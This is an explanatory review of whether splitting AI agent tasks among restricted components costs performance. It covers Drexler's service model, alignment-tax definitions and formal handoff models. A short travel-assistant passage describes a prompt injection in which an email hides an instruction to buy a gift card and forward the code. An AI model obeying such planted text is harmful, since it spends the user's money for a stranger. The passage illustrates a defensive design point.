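# The performance cost of modular AI agents compared with single-agent systems

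## What is being compared, and what the safety tax is

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task over many steps, choosing what to do at each one. Developers generally either give one model the whole task or divide it among several components that pass their results on. Some AI safety researchers favour the second, modular design because no component then has all the information and all the permissions. But dividing the task may make the agent worse at its job, slower or more expensive, and a developer with competitors may refuse to use the design if these drawbacks are large.

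### One agent or several

A language model only turns text into more text. It becomes an agent when a program around it gives it tools. The model writes a request, such as a flight search, and the program runs it and adds the result to the text the model reads at the next step. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025; Google and MIT) formalizes this loop. At step *t*, the agent picks an action based on its history *h*(*t*), the environment returns an observation, and *h*(*t*+1) is *h*(*t*) plus that action and observation. A model's *context* is the text it reads to produce its next output. In a simple agent, the context is the whole history, so it grows with every step.

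A *single agent* here means one model working in one continuous context with all the tools. Some authors call this design monolithic. Kim and colleagues count an agent as single even when it reasons at length or reviews its own work, since everything still happens in one loop. A *modular system* divides the task among components, each with its own context and often its own tools. A modular system whose components are language-model agents is usually called a multi-agent system.

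Suppose a user asks an assistant to book her travel to a conference whose details are in her inbox. A single agent opens the mailbox and reads the invitation, a message about hotels, and a note from her sister saying that Friday's dinner starts at 7 p.m. The note is still in the agent's context when it searches for flights, so it rejects one that lands at 7:40 p.m. on Friday and pays for an earlier one with the stored card.

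The same job can be split among four components. A mail component, which can only read the inbox, writes a summary with the city, the dates and the hotel. A search component, which never sees the inbox, uses that summary to find three itineraries. A coordinating component picks one, and a booking component, which holds the card, pays for it. Each point where one component passes its work to another is a *handoff*. The summary probably leaves out the dinner, because its relevance isn't clear until the flight times are known, so the system books a flight that lands at 19:40 without taking the dinner into account. Kim and colleagues write that in a multi-agent system "the global context must be compressed into inter-agent messages", and compression loses detail.

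Now suppose a stranger sends an email with a hidden instruction to buy a gift card and forward the code. This is a *prompt injection*, an instruction planted in data to redirect the agent that reads it. The single agent reads the email with access to the payment tool. In the split system, the mail component may be misled just as easily, but it cannot pay for anything. The attack is harder because the instruction has to get through the same narrow summary that lost the dinner, and then mislead another component as well.

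Modular systems differ in which components communicate, and Kim and colleagues distinguish four layouts. In an independent layout, the agents don't communicate, and the program combines their outputs at the end. For example, three agents might each plan the whole trip, with a vote to choose between the plans. In a centralised layout, an agent called the orchestrator assigns work to the others and collects the results, roughly as in the travel example. In a decentralised layout, agents message each other directly, so a flight agent and a hotel agent can negotiate dates. A hybrid layout has an orchestrator but also lets the workers message each other directly. Security researchers add another layout, in which a planner works from the user's request alone and never sees untrusted data such as the emails.

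In its guide *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, advises developers to start with the simplest layout that could work, because it has seen teams choose layouts that sound sophisticated.

### Three meanings of "modular"

The word "modular" covers fresh contexts, restricted permissions and different models, which a developer can choose separately. For example, Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* (2026) explains that the main agent in Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, can start a subagent for a side task. The subagent begins without the conversation history and returns only its result. The file that defines the subagent can also limit its tools and name another model to run it.

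A fresh context mostly helps performance. Garg (2026), in *The Orchestrator's Tax*, argues that a subagent is valuable more for what it keeps out of the orchestrator's context than for speed, though he bases the argument on one incident and calls it exploratory. Teaching slides from UT Austin add that a reviewer with a fresh context did not choose the implementation, so it can criticize it without contradicting its own earlier decisions. The slides also call isolation "an information design choice, not a magic quality multiplier". Isolation is not a safety measure by itself, because a subagent with a clean context and every tool can do as much damage as the agent that started it.

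Anthropic's sample security reviewer can read and search files but has no tool for editing them. It is a *restricted component*, meaning one that a developer deliberately denies some information, tools or permissions for safety or security. Using a different model for the reviewer may save money and make the review more independent, since two copies of the same model are likely to share its mistakes.

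A study that gives four agents fresh contexts but identical tools and the same underlying model tests only the effect of fresh contexts. But the safety case for modularity rests mainly on restricting permissions and information, and to a lesser degree on using different models.

### Why safety researchers want the split

The fullest early statement of that case is *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a book-length report by the engineer K. Eric Drexler for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. It proposes "comprehensive AI services", a pool of systems that each do a job such as translation or aircraft design, and that call on narrower systems to do it. Earlier studies of advanced AI had typically pictured a single mind-like agent pursuing its own goals. According to the forum entry *AI Services (CAIS)*, a service delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded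 time. The pool as a whole would have general intelligence, because one of its services would be building new services.

Drexler's main safety argument is that developers can control what information goes into each component, even though neural networks are opaque and may remain so. A component cannot pass on information it lacks, however the components encode their messages, so limiting what one component knows also limits what others can learn from it. Boundaries between components also make a system easier to monitor. For example, a food-delivery planner would be expected to call on cooking services, so a call to a service for synthesising neurotoxins should set off a warning. Developers can also test components separately and have some criticise the proposals of others, provided the critics are independent enough to disagree. Drexler also expected cost pressure to lead developers to remove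 abilities that a component doesn't need for its job, because keeping them is expensive.

Drexler claimed that all this involves no sacrifice of efficiency or generality. His 2019 report supports that claim, which is the one at issue here, with arguments but no measurements. He draws an analogy with software engineering, where dividing a program into modules is good practice. He also argues that a single general agent would need all the same functions anyway, with the complexity hidden inside it. He mentioned the criticism that structured systems might be costly to develop, and replied that engineers build such systems from parts rather than by taking apart a finished whole. This reply fits his example of a self-driving car with a voice interface, but it fits much less well when the finished whole already exists and any developer can rent it.

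"Tasks that require absent information cannot be performed", Drexler wrote, and he meant this as a means of control. The same restriction causes the loss for the traveller with a dinner on Friday. Drexler also didn't think the design made AI safe by itself. He warned that services coupled together might develop agent-like behaviour that nobody intended, and called for further study of how to avoid it.

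### The foundation-model objection

One month after the report, OpenAI published GPT-2, and the field moved towards *foundation models*, large general models that developers train once and then adapt to many tasks. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a post written more than four years later, argues that Drexler had missed this. It interprets the 2019 picture as one in which developers train a separate model from scratch for each task. That is practical when training takes little compute, but extremely wasteful once adequate performance takes around 10^25 arithmetic operations. A commenter went further and said that the field could have become modular but had not, since three big laboratories had produced three big foundation models, whose copies shared the same memories and largely the same values.

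The reply to the objection seems right as far as it goes. Developers can still build a divided system from a general model, just as firms divide labour among versatile human assistants. The objection refutes the forecast of many specialised models, but leaves open whether developers will give copies of one general model separate contexts and permissions.

*AI System to Model Innovation*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes how abilities that engineers first obtain from systems of several parts later move into single models. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, combined the choice of moves and the evaluation of positions in one network. Prompting a model to write out its reasoning led to OpenAI's o1. If this pattern is general, a modular system's performance advantage may disappear with the next model, which weakens the performance case for splitting. A permission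 boundary cannot move into the model in the same way, because merging the two sides of the boundary removes the protection.

Drexler has since conceded that language models show one system can have broad abilities, which he thinks weakens his argument from complexity significantly but not decisively. He still considers his larger picture vindicated. His later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* observes that systems made of many components have become dominant and that orchestrating them has become central. He now compares the right design to an institution in which some components propose plans, others criticise them, humans choose, and specialised systems carry out bounded tasks. This structure is supposed to produce trustworthy results even if no single component deserves trust. The specialisation is now largely in the roles that models play rather than in the models themselves.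 He still relies on diversity among proposers and critics to prevent collusion, and a system that fills every role with copies of one model has less of that diversity.

Clark (2026), in *My agents are working. Are yours?*, credits Drexler with foreseeing, before ChatGPT, that powerful AI would first arrive as a collection of services. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) describes a "patchwork" route by which general intelligence might emerge from a network of specialised agents, and treats this as a risk that high costs of deploying agents would delay. On that view, cheap coordination between components is partly a danger.

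### The safety tax

A *safety tax*, often called an alignment tax, is what a developer gives up in performance, money or time by choosing the safer design. The entry on LessWrong, a forum for discussion of AI risk, describes a range from no tax, where nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe version, to a maximum tax, where making the system safe destroys all of its usefulness. It also gives two responses from the researcher Paul Christiano, which are to find actors willing to accept the tax and to reduce it through technical work.

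*Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (Leike, 2022), written when Jan Leike led the safety team at OpenAI, divides the safety tax into three kinds. A *performance tax* is a loss of ability compared with the unaligned baseline. A *development tax* is the effort and expense of making the system safe, such as researchers' time and computing. A *time-to-deployment tax* is the delay before a safe version is ready. Leike was writing about training a single model, but the same division applies to modular agents. In the travel assistant, the late arrival is a performance tax, writing the permission rules is a development tax, and the weeks spent testing the components together are a time-to-deployment tax.

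Leike also proposed measuring lost performance by how much extra computing the safer system needs, while running, to match the baseline score. If it must always produce two answers and keep the better one, it uses twice the computing and the tax is 100%. In his second example, the system must produce four answers on a tenth of tasks. Leike put the tax at 40%, but a reader of his post on LessWrong pointed out that total computing is 4 × 10% + 1 × 90% = 130% of the baseline, a tax of 30%.

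The method assumes that more computing can restore the lost performance, but this may not be true for restricted components. If the flight search was not given information about the dinner, running it four times will not supply that information. A developer can recover this part of the loss only by passing more information across the boundary, which gives up some of the protection.

Leike thought that even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, since customers can switch between models easily. This was a judgement based on little data. His example was OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less adoption, though he noted that the products differed in other ways. He also allowed that the tax can be negative. Outside a market, developers can tolerate a far higher tax. If the computing for AI-run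 alignment research would cost 1% of a new model's development budget, a 1,000% tax would raise that to only 11%.

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, had earlier distinguished three ways a system can compete with its rivals. It is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as they do, cost-competitive if it is no more expensive to build and run, and date-competitive if it is ready about as soon. Leike's conversion into computing combines performance and running cost in a single measure. Keeping them separate, as Kokotajlo does, is often more useful for modular agents, because a team of agents can match a single agent's score while using several times as much text.

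Which shortfall matters depends on the kind of competition. Kokotajlo imagines a race in which the first project past some threshold takes control. In that race, a system that is twice as capable and half the price still loses if it arrives 100 days late. He also imagines an economy that fills up with AI agents over decades, where cost and performance determine which systems succeed and the arrival date hardly matters. He offers both scenarios as illustrations rather than forecasts.

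A mathematical definition came only recently, in *What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026). Young treats a model's internal state as a point in a high-dimensional space and assumes that safety and each capability correspond to directions in that space. The tax rate τ is the squared length of the safety direction's projection onto the space that the capability directions span. It runs from 0, where a developer can improve safety without affecting capability, to 1, where every gain in safety changes some capability. For a fixed amount of change to the model, a developer can achieve √(1 − τ) of the greatest possible safety gain without losing capability, which is 80% when τ = 0.36. Young also derives one part of the tax that shrinks as models grow and another that depends on the structure of the data. The theory covers only changes inside a single model, so it can't be used to estimate how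 much performance is lost when one component hands a task to another.

### Relative change and percentage points

Researchers report the performance loss from modularity in *percentage points* or as a *relative change*, which are easy to confuse. If a single agent completes 50% of its tasks and a modular system completes 40%, the difference between the scores is 10 percentage points. Dividing that difference by the single agent's score gives a relative loss of 20%.

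Kim and colleagues report their headline results as relative changes, ranging from a gain of 80.8% on financial reasoning to a loss of 70.0% on sequential planning. The number of tasks gained or lost also depends on the starting success rate. A 70% relative loss lowers a success rate of 50% by 35 points, to 15%, but lowers a rate of 10% by only 7 points, to 3%. Large relative gains are possible only when the starting rate is low enough, since a rate above about 55% cannot rise by 80.8% without passing 100%.

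When success rates are close to 100%, a loss can look small in both percentage points and relative terms. A fall from 98% to 96% is 2 points, or about 2% in relative terms, but it doubles the number of failed tasks. Developers may care most about the number of failures when an assistant spends its user's money.

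## Theory: when splitting a task must lose and when it can win

One proof shows that splitting a task among agents can never help, and another shows that a team's advantage grows without limit as tasks get longer. Both are valid, but they rest on different assumptions about how well a single agent uses a long context, what agents lose when they pass work on, and whether to count the extra computing. A model from October 2026 includes all three factors and gives the task length at which splitting starts to help.

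### A message cannot add information

The simplest argument against splitting comes from Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything in the single agent's context, and *M* a message that some component writes after reading *C*. In the travel example, *Y* is the right flight, *C* is the inbox, and *M* is the mail component's summary. Since the summary depends only on the inbox, a standard theorem called the data processing inequality applies:

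I(*Y*; *C*) ≥ I(*Y*; *M*)

Here I(*Y*; *C*) is the mutual information between *Y* and *C*, which measures how much knowing *C* reduces uncertainty about *Y*. The mail component's summary cannot contain more information about the right flight than the inbox did, however well it is written.

More information doesn't guarantee fewer errors, so Tran and Kiela add a second step. Suppose an agent chooses flights well from the summary alone. A single agent with the whole inbox could write the same summary, choose in the same way, and be right exactly as often. The best strategy using the inbox is therefore at least as good as the best strategy using the summary. The two are equally good when the summary contains everything relevant, including the time of Friday's dinner.

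This argument compares the best possible strategies, so it assumes that the single agent gets everything useful out of its context, which Tran and Kiela call "perfect context utilization". A real model with 500 emails in its context may overlook the note about dinner. To allow for this, Tran and Kiela replace *C* with a degraded version, in which some details are missing or buried among distractions. The summary can be more informative than this degraded version, though still not more informative than the original inbox. A component that reads twenty emails at a time might preserve more information than a single agent uses from all 500.

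They therefore predict that single agents will do better when contexts are short and clean, and that this advantage will shrink as contexts get worse. In their experiments on questions that combine several facts, single agents generally matched or beat teams of agents with the same budget of thinking tokens. But the inequality has no term for computation, so it can't show how close either design gets to its best strategy on a given budget.

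### What a lossy message costs

*On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) proves a similar result for any network of agents in which messages never loop back to an earlier agent. All the agents may read shared material, such as the user's request and retrieved documents, and an agent may also receive its own outside signal, such as the result of a database query. Messages pass from agent to agent until the last one acts. Without new outside signals, no such network can beat a single ideal decision maker that has the same information. For example, a planner, a critic and a reviewer that all read the same documents add no information about the answer.

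They also work out how much a message loses. The measure is log loss, a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the decision maker gave to what turned out to be true. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A decision maker that was certain of the truth pays nothing, and one that gave it a 50% chance pays log 2, or about 0.69 nats. Let *H* be the full information upstream and *M* what reaches the last agent. Using *M* instead of *H* raises the lowest achievable average log loss by exactly

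I(*Y*; *H* | *M*)

This is the information about the answer that *H* contains and *M* lacks. Suppose the full inbox determines whether the 19:40 flight is acceptable, but without the note about dinner the flight is equally likely to be acceptable or not. A summary that omits the note loses 0.69 nats of this information, while one that includes it loses none, even if it leaves out everything else in the inbox.

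A message can be accurate and still leave out the information its receiver needs. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) examines agents that each report a probability based on their own evidence, and gives an example in which accurate reports lose log 2 nats. In a simple case of this kind, two agents each see one coin, and a third must say whether the coins match. The first two can each truthfully report a 50% chance of a match. The third learns nothing from these reports, although the two coins together settle the question.

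The loss therefore depends on what the designer asks each component to report. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of finding the second-smallest number in a long text that has been cut into chunks. The right answer may be lost if each worker returns only the second-smallest number in its chunk, but the agent that combines the results can always find it if each worker returns its two smallest numbers. This works only because the planner has the final question in advance, which the mail component in the travel example did not.

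Ao and colleagues tested their theory on 200 four-option exam questions with OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini. A single agent got 90.7% right. In the relays, the first agent wrote an analysis of the question without answering it, each later agent saw only the previous agent's message, and the last agent chose an option. Accuracy was 41.2% with two agents, 43.5% with three and 22.5% with five, which is below the 25% expected from guessing. This is a severe test, since most real systems would at least pass the question along.

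The form of the message also mattered. On 50 of the questions, a three-stage relay scored 58.1% when agents passed on prose and 75.2% when they passed on four probabilities, one per option. But an agent that sends probabilities has in effect answered the question, and the prose relay's first agent was told not to answer. Some of the gain may therefore come from letting the first agent answer rather than from the format.

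The theorem doesn't rule out gains from components that bring in new information. Ao and colleagues asked a single agent about 200 fictional entities, and accuracy rose from 24.3% to 82.7% when it could look them up. Access to Wikipedia didn't help with the exam questions, presumably because the model already knew most of what it needed. A single agent with all the tools can usually make the same lookups as a team, so this exception rarely favours splitting. Splitting could help where a rule forbids any one agent to read two sets of records, because a split system might still use both.

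### Why repeated attempts favour the team

Tang, Liang and colleagues (2025) reach the opposite conclusion in *On the Importance of Task Complexity in Evaluating LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* by modeling errors instead of information. They describe a task by its depth *d*, the number of sequential reasoning steps, and its width *w*, the number of different skills each step needs. If an agent applies each skill correctly with probability *q*, it gets a step right with probability *p* = *q*^*w*. A single agent must get every step right, so it succeeds with probability *p*^*d*.

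In the team, *N* agents attempt every step. If at least one of them finds the right answer, an aggregator picks it out with probability *r*. In the form that the proofs use, the team succeeds with probability

[*r*(1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*)]^*d*

Suppose each agent gets 90% of steps right, and a team has three agents and a perfect aggregator. All three miss the same step only once in a thousand times. Over ten steps, a single agent succeeds 35% of the time and the team 99%. Over fifty steps, those rates fall to 0.5% and 95%. The team's relative gain grows from 184% to more than 18,000%, mostly because the single agent's success rate approaches zero.

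Tang and colleagues prove that this relative gain increases with both depth and width. It grows without limit as depth increases, but levels off at (*rN*)^*d* − 1 as width increases. When each attempt is very unlikely to succeed, *N* attempts are about *N* times as likely as one to produce a success, and greater difficulty cannot raise that ratio above *N*.

The theorem shows how an advantage on each step compounds, but its proof assumes that the team is more accurate than the single agent on each step. With an aggregator that picks out the right answer 90% of the time, the team in the example gets 0.9 × 0.999 = 89.9% of steps right, slightly fewer than the single agent's 90%. The team then does worse at every depth, and by a growing ratio.

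Most of the gain comes from two further assumptions. The first is that the team's extra computing need not be counted, although the team makes *N* attempts at every step and the single agent makes one. The second is that the agents' errors are independent. Tang and colleagues justify this by noting that each agent writes its final answer separately, but copies of one model that have read the same discussion may well still make the same mistake.

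Their experiments found larger gains on deeper and wider problems, as the theory predicts. They compared a debate among several agents with one agent reasoning step by step, but did not give both the same amount of computing, so the extra attempts alone may explain the result. Their model leaves out handing parts of a task from one agent to another, and it assumes that a single agent doesn't get worse as its context grows. The theorem is about repetition, which a developer can also apply to a single agent by running each step three times.

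### A model with both costs

Ao and colleagues assume an ideal decision maker with unlimited capacity, and Tang and colleagues give the single agent the same success rate at every step. Real models tend to make more errors as their context fills, and splitting the work can avoid some of them. Xu and colleagues include this effect in their theory of long documents. They divide the total loss into information lost by cutting up the text, model errors caused by long input, and errors made when an agent combines the results. If a single model's loss grows faster than linearly with the length of the text, while the loss per chunk stays bounded, splitting must win beyond some length, though the proof doesn't give that length.

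Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, calculate it for tasks that consist of a chain of steps. Their example is an agent that reconciles a ledger, one transaction per step. Let ε(*c*) be the probability that the agent gets a step wrong with *c* tokens in its context. They define the log-loss of the step as

*g*(*c*) = −log(1 − ε(*c*))

For small error rates, the log-loss is close to the error rate itself, so a 1% chance of error gives a log-loss of about 0.01. Log-losses are useful here because multiplying the steps' success probabilities corresponds to adding their log-losses. If the log-losses of all the steps sum to *G*, the whole task succeeds with probability e^(−*G*). A step's log-loss *g* is based on its chance of success, so it differs from the log loss that Ao and colleagues use for predictions.

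A single agent starts with a task description of *c*₀ tokens, and each step adds *k* tokens. At step *t* it therefore has *c*₀ + *kt* tokens in its context. Over *L* steps its total log-loss is

*G*(single) = *g*(*c*₀ + *k*) + *g*(*c*₀ + 2*k*) + … + *g*(*c*₀ + *Lk*)

Now suppose that a fresh agent does each step. The first agent is in the same position as before. Every later agent gets the task description and a summary of *s* tokens from its predecessor, so it always has *c*₀ + *s* + *k* tokens in its context. It also pays a handoff cost *h*, the extra log-loss from having a summary instead of the full record. The total is

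*G*(split) = *g*(*c*₀ + *k*) + (*L* − 1) × [*g*(*c*₀ + *s* + *k*) + *h*]

Anchan and Sen define *h* to exclude any benefit from the shorter context, which keeps the two effects separate. A developer can measure *h* by running the same steps once from the full history and once from a summary, then correcting for the difference in length.

The first step has the same log-loss in both designs, so it cancels. From the second step on, the single agent incurs an *attention tax*, its log-loss minus that of a fresh agent. Splitting wins when the total attention tax exceeds the total cost of the *L* − 1 handoffs.

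The formula becomes simple if log-loss rises in a straight line, *g*(*c*) = *g*₀ + λ*c*, where λ is the extra log-loss per token of context. The attention tax at step *t* is then λ[*k*(*t* − 1) − *s*]. Adding this up from step 2 to step *L* gives (*L* − 1)(λ*kL*/2 − λ*s*). The handoffs cost (*L* − 1)*h*. Dividing both by *L* − 1, splitting wins when λ*kL*/2 − λ*s* > *h*, or

*L* > 2(*h* + λ*s*) / (λ*k*)

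The threshold is higher when handoffs add a lot of overhead or summaries are long. It is lower when each step adds a lot of text or the model performs poorly on long contexts.

### The ledger example

To illustrate the formulas, Anchan and Sen chose plausible numbers for the ledger. The task description is 1,000 tokens, each transaction adds *k* = 400, and a summary takes *s* = 300. The log-loss is *g*(*c*) = 0.002 + 0.000005*c*, so λ = 5 × 10⁻⁶. With these values, a single agent gets the first transaction wrong about 1% of the time, the 22nd about 5% and the 100th about 19%. The handoff cost is *h* = 0.02, so about one handoff in fifty spoils the task.

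With these values, λ*k* = 0.002 and λ*s* = 0.0015, and the threshold is 2 × 0.0215 / 0.002 = 21.5, so handing over after every transaction first beats the single agent on a ledger of 22 transactions. At that length, the chain of fresh agents gets the whole ledger right 52.2% of the time, compared with 51.7% for the single agent.

The threshold is sensitive to the inputs. Raising *h* to 0.05 moves it to 52 transactions. If each step instead added 2,000 tokens, as a step that reads long documents might, splitting would win from the fifth step.

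Handing over after every transaction is also wasteful. If each agent does *m* steps before handing over, longer turns mean fewer handoffs but fuller contexts. On a long task, the part of the cost per step that depends on *m* is approximately

λ*km*/2 + *h*/*m*

The first term is the average attention cost and the second is each step's share of a handoff. The sum is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives

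*m* = √(2*h* / (λ*k*))

For the ledger, this is √(0.04 / 0.002) = √20, or about 4.5 transactions per agent. Because of the square root, quadrupling the handoff penalty only doubles the best number of steps. For a ledger of 100 transactions, the model gives the following chances of getting every transaction right.

| Transactions per agent | Handoffs | Chance that the whole ledger is right |
|---|---|---|
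| 100 (single agent) | 0 | 0.002% |
| 50 | 1 | 0.3% |
| 20 | 4 | 5.0% |
| 10 | 9 | 12.1% |
| 5 | 19 | 16.2% |
| 4 | 24 | 16.1% |
| 2 | 49 | 11.9% |
| 1 | 99 | 4.8% |

Chunk size matters about as much as the choice to split. Giving each agent one transaction does no better than giving it twenty. But a fairly wide range of chunk sizes works well, so a developer with only rough estimates of *h* and λ should still get most of the benefit.

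Larger chunks also make splitting worthwhile on ledgers much shorter than 22 transactions. On a ledger of eight, two agents that do four transactions each succeed 88.5% of the time, compared with 88.0% for a single agent. The formula that gives 22 applies only to a handoff after every step, so it overstates how long a task must be before some form of splitting helps.

Even the best design in the table fails five times out of six. A fresh agent still gets about 1% of transactions wrong, and over 100 transactions this alone limits success to 41%, even if handoffs add no overhead and lose no information. Splitting can remove the errors that a long context causes, but it can't make a model better at the individual steps.

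A longer summary lowers *h* but takes up room in the next agent's context. With one step per agent, the summary is the best length when one more token would lower *h* by exactly λ. In the ledger example, adding 100 tokens to the summary is worthwhile if it lowers *h* by more than 0.0005.

Very long tasks need almost perfect handoffs. Whatever else the agents do, success cannot exceed e^(−(*L*−1)*h*), so a million handoffs require an *h* of around one in a million or less. A system that completed a million-step puzzle met this condition by passing on the puzzle's complete state instead of a summary.

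### When splitting never wins

Suppose the model is equally reliable at every context length, so its degradation curve is flat and λ = 0. Each step is then as likely to succeed in one design as in the other, but the split system can also fail at its handoffs. It therefore can't beat the single agent at any task length or chunk size, and it ties only if the handoffs add no errors.

This special case agrees with the results of Tran and Kiela and of Ao and colleagues, who both assume a single agent that a long context doesn't impair. According to Anchan and Sen, Tran and Kiela reach their conclusion from the same premise by a different argument, but the match with Ao and colleagues is only an analogy. The loss in Ao and colleagues' work concerns an ideal decision maker, while *h* concerns whichever model is running.

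Better models should raise the threshold substantially. If λ in the ledger example were a tenth as large, handing over after every transaction would first win at 202 transactions instead of 22. That fits CSET's observation that abilities first obtained from multi-part systems tend to move into single models. However, handoffs may also improve with better models, and a lower *h* would reduce the threshold.

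Splitting can win even if the error rate rises with context and then levels off. Anchan and Sen show that some chunk size wins on sufficiently long tasks if and only if the attention tax that a fresh agent avoids adds up to more than *h* over some number of steps. In one of their numerical examples, *h* is 0.204 and the attention tax on a single step never exceeds 0.163, so handing over after every step never wins. Handing over after every second step wins from a depth of 28, because each handoff then avoids the tax on two steps.

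Whether a model's error rate rises with context length can depend on what counts as an error. Anchan and Sen gave the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b arithmetic problems after up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text. The share of wrong results stayed between 3.5% and 6%, but the share of responses without the required answer line rose from zero to 25.5%. A program that needs that line would fail on all of those responses. A developer could probably fix much of this by repeating the instruction next to the question, which would take less effort than splitting the task.

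### Parallel attempts or longer thinking

The gains in Tang and colleagues' theorem come from repeated attempts, so a fair test would let the single agent use the same extra computing to think for longer. Anchan and Sen compare *N* parallel attempts, decided by majority vote, with one attempt that has *N* times the thinking budget.

Both methods eventually stop improving. Longer reasoning reduces a model's errors, but some problems stay unsolved however long it runs. Voting removes errors that differ between copies, because the correct copies outvote the others, but it can't remove an error that most copies share. With a very large budget, the better method is the one whose error rate levels off lower.

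To quantify this, they assume that all the copies succeed or fail together with probability ρ, and otherwise independently. If each copy fails with probability ε, a vote among many copies still fails with probability ρε. In one example, a single attempt fails 16.1% of the time, and unlimited thinking would lower this to 8%. Voting can lower it to 3.2% at ρ = 0.2 but only to 12.9% at ρ = 0.8, and it matches unlimited thinking at ρ ≈ 0.5. The theorem of Tang and colleagues corresponds to ρ = 0 with unlimited computing, where enough attempts remove every error except the aggregator's.

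The correlation between copies doesn't fully determine how well voting works. Voting can overcome a modest average correlation if the copies agree slightly more often than chance on every question, but not if nearly all of them fail on the same few questions. For a failure rate of 5.5% and a correlation of 0.12, the remaining error is 0.7% under the simple assumption above but could be as high as 3.1%. The model also somewhat underestimates voting, because the right answer can win with less than half of the votes if the wrong copies give different answers.

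*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) presents a theory of organisations of agents that includes correlated errors, lossy messages and a hard limit on context. An agent that reads everyone's reports can only take as many as fit in its context. Fifty reports of 2,000 tokens would fill a context of 100,000, so a larger team needs intermediate agents to summarise. Each extra layer can strengthen a weak signal by combining several votes, or lose it through correlated errors and lossy messages. Depending on which effect is stronger, a deep hierarchy's accuracy either settles well above chance or falls to chance.

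In their theory, a team beats a single agent on the same total budget when accuracy grows faster with the number of agents than with the computing given to one agent. This comparison applies while accuracy still has room to grow. They tested the predicted boundaries only in simulations that share the theory's assumptions. They also agree with Ao and colleagues that, without context limits, sending everything to one central agent works best.

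Experiments suggest that whether splitting a task helps depends on the kind of problem. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) shows that one long chain of reasoning can do as well as exponentially many short ones at determining whether points in a network are connected. An agent finds a long path by following it link by link, and a vote among agents that all stopped early can't recover the links they never reached. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) similarly reports that, on tasks with many steps to execute, majority voting did not match step-by-step thinking when both used the same number of tokens.

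The evidence on competition mathematics conflicts. *The Sequential Edge* (2025) reports that when the final vote gives more weight to confident answers, sequential attempts that build on one another beat parallel attempts using the same amount of compute. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found the reverse for three other models on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest. The two studies used different models and combined the attempts differently, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

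### What the model leaves out

Anchan and Sen's model assumes that steps fail independently and that a single wrong step ruins the task. Actual failures cluster because some ledgers are harder than others. A single agent therefore succeeds on more ledgers than the formula predicts, so the model somewhat overstates the benefit of splitting. Real agents can also notice and correct earlier mistakes. It is less clear how this affects the benefit of splitting, since a single agent has the full record to check against, while a fresh agent may be more willing to question it.

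The basic model assumes the handoff cost *h* is the same at every boundary. But a summary has to support more work when the next agent's turn is longer, so *h* probably rises with *m*, and the square-root rule would then give chunks that are too long. The model also assumes *h* is never negative, which rules out a summary that helps by removing misleading material. The straight-line error curve is only an approximation over a limited range. If errors stay rare up to some context length and then rise quickly, each agent should work until it approaches that length.

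The comparison gives both designs the same thinking budget per step but leaves out the compute used for reading. A single agent generally reprocesses its whole context at every step, so on long tasks it can use more compute even when both designs write the same amount. When Anchan and Sen measured *h* and the degradation curve on a real ledger task, the theory correctly predicted the better design at all three lengths they tried. However, they tested only one model on one kind of task, and every length was past the predicted threshold.

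In this model, a summary is also final, but a real agent can often go back to the source. Ao and colleagues analyse a case where it can. Someone inspects ten resources and a backup that is at one of 1,024 locations. A ten-bit report can say either whether each of the ten resources is available or where the backup is, but not both. If most requests concern the ten resources, reporting their availability gives more correct answers immediately. But finding the backup could then take 1,023 checks, whereas if the report gives the backup's location, any request takes at most one check. A good handoff should therefore include the facts that would be hardest to find again, even if they are unlikely to be needed.

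The model describes fresh contexts better than restricted components. Its formulas assume that the developer chooses the chunk size and summary length that give the best performance. In a system designed for safety, the boundaries fall where permissions change, and a security rule may limit what can cross them. For example, the mail component might be allowed to return only a city, two dates and a hotel. If such a limit raised the handoff cost in the ledger example to 0.1, so that about one handoff in ten spoiled the task, handing over after every transaction would improve performance only on tasks of at least 102 transactions. On shorter tasks, the developer would be accepting worse performance in exchange for the protection.

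## Controlled experiments that give single agents and teams the same compute

Anchan and Sen's model shows when splitting a task should be worthwhile, but most of its inputs are unknown for real tasks. Experiments can compare single agents and teams directly, though the comparison is fair only if both get similar resources.

### How extra compute can look like teamwork

A team of *K* agents that exchange messages for *T* rounds makes about *KT* model calls, and many studies have compared such teams with one answer from one call. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, illustrates the problem with this comparison using results that Choi and colleagues published in 2025. Across 14 combinations of model and benchmark, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average. A majority vote among the initial answers of five copies of the model was right 74.7% of the time, and debate among the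 copies then lowered accuracy to 71.5%. Comparing only the debate result with the single answer would credit discussion with a gain that came from the extra attempts.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited nine studies in this way, including those by Kim and colleagues and by Tran and Kiela. Five of the nine compared teams with both a single answer and a combination of several independent answers. Teams beat the single answer in 123 of those comparisons, but in 53 of the 123 they did not beat the combined answers. Most of those 53 wins were already small enough to be chance. Six of the nine studies were designed to question the value of teams, so the share of wins that disappear in this way may be lower in the wider literature.

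A comparison can be informative even if the single agent and the team use different amounts of compute. If a single agent matches a team while using less compute, the team gained nothing from coordination, because the single agent could do at least as well with equal compute. A team's better result can be credited to coordination only if the single agent had at least as much compute.

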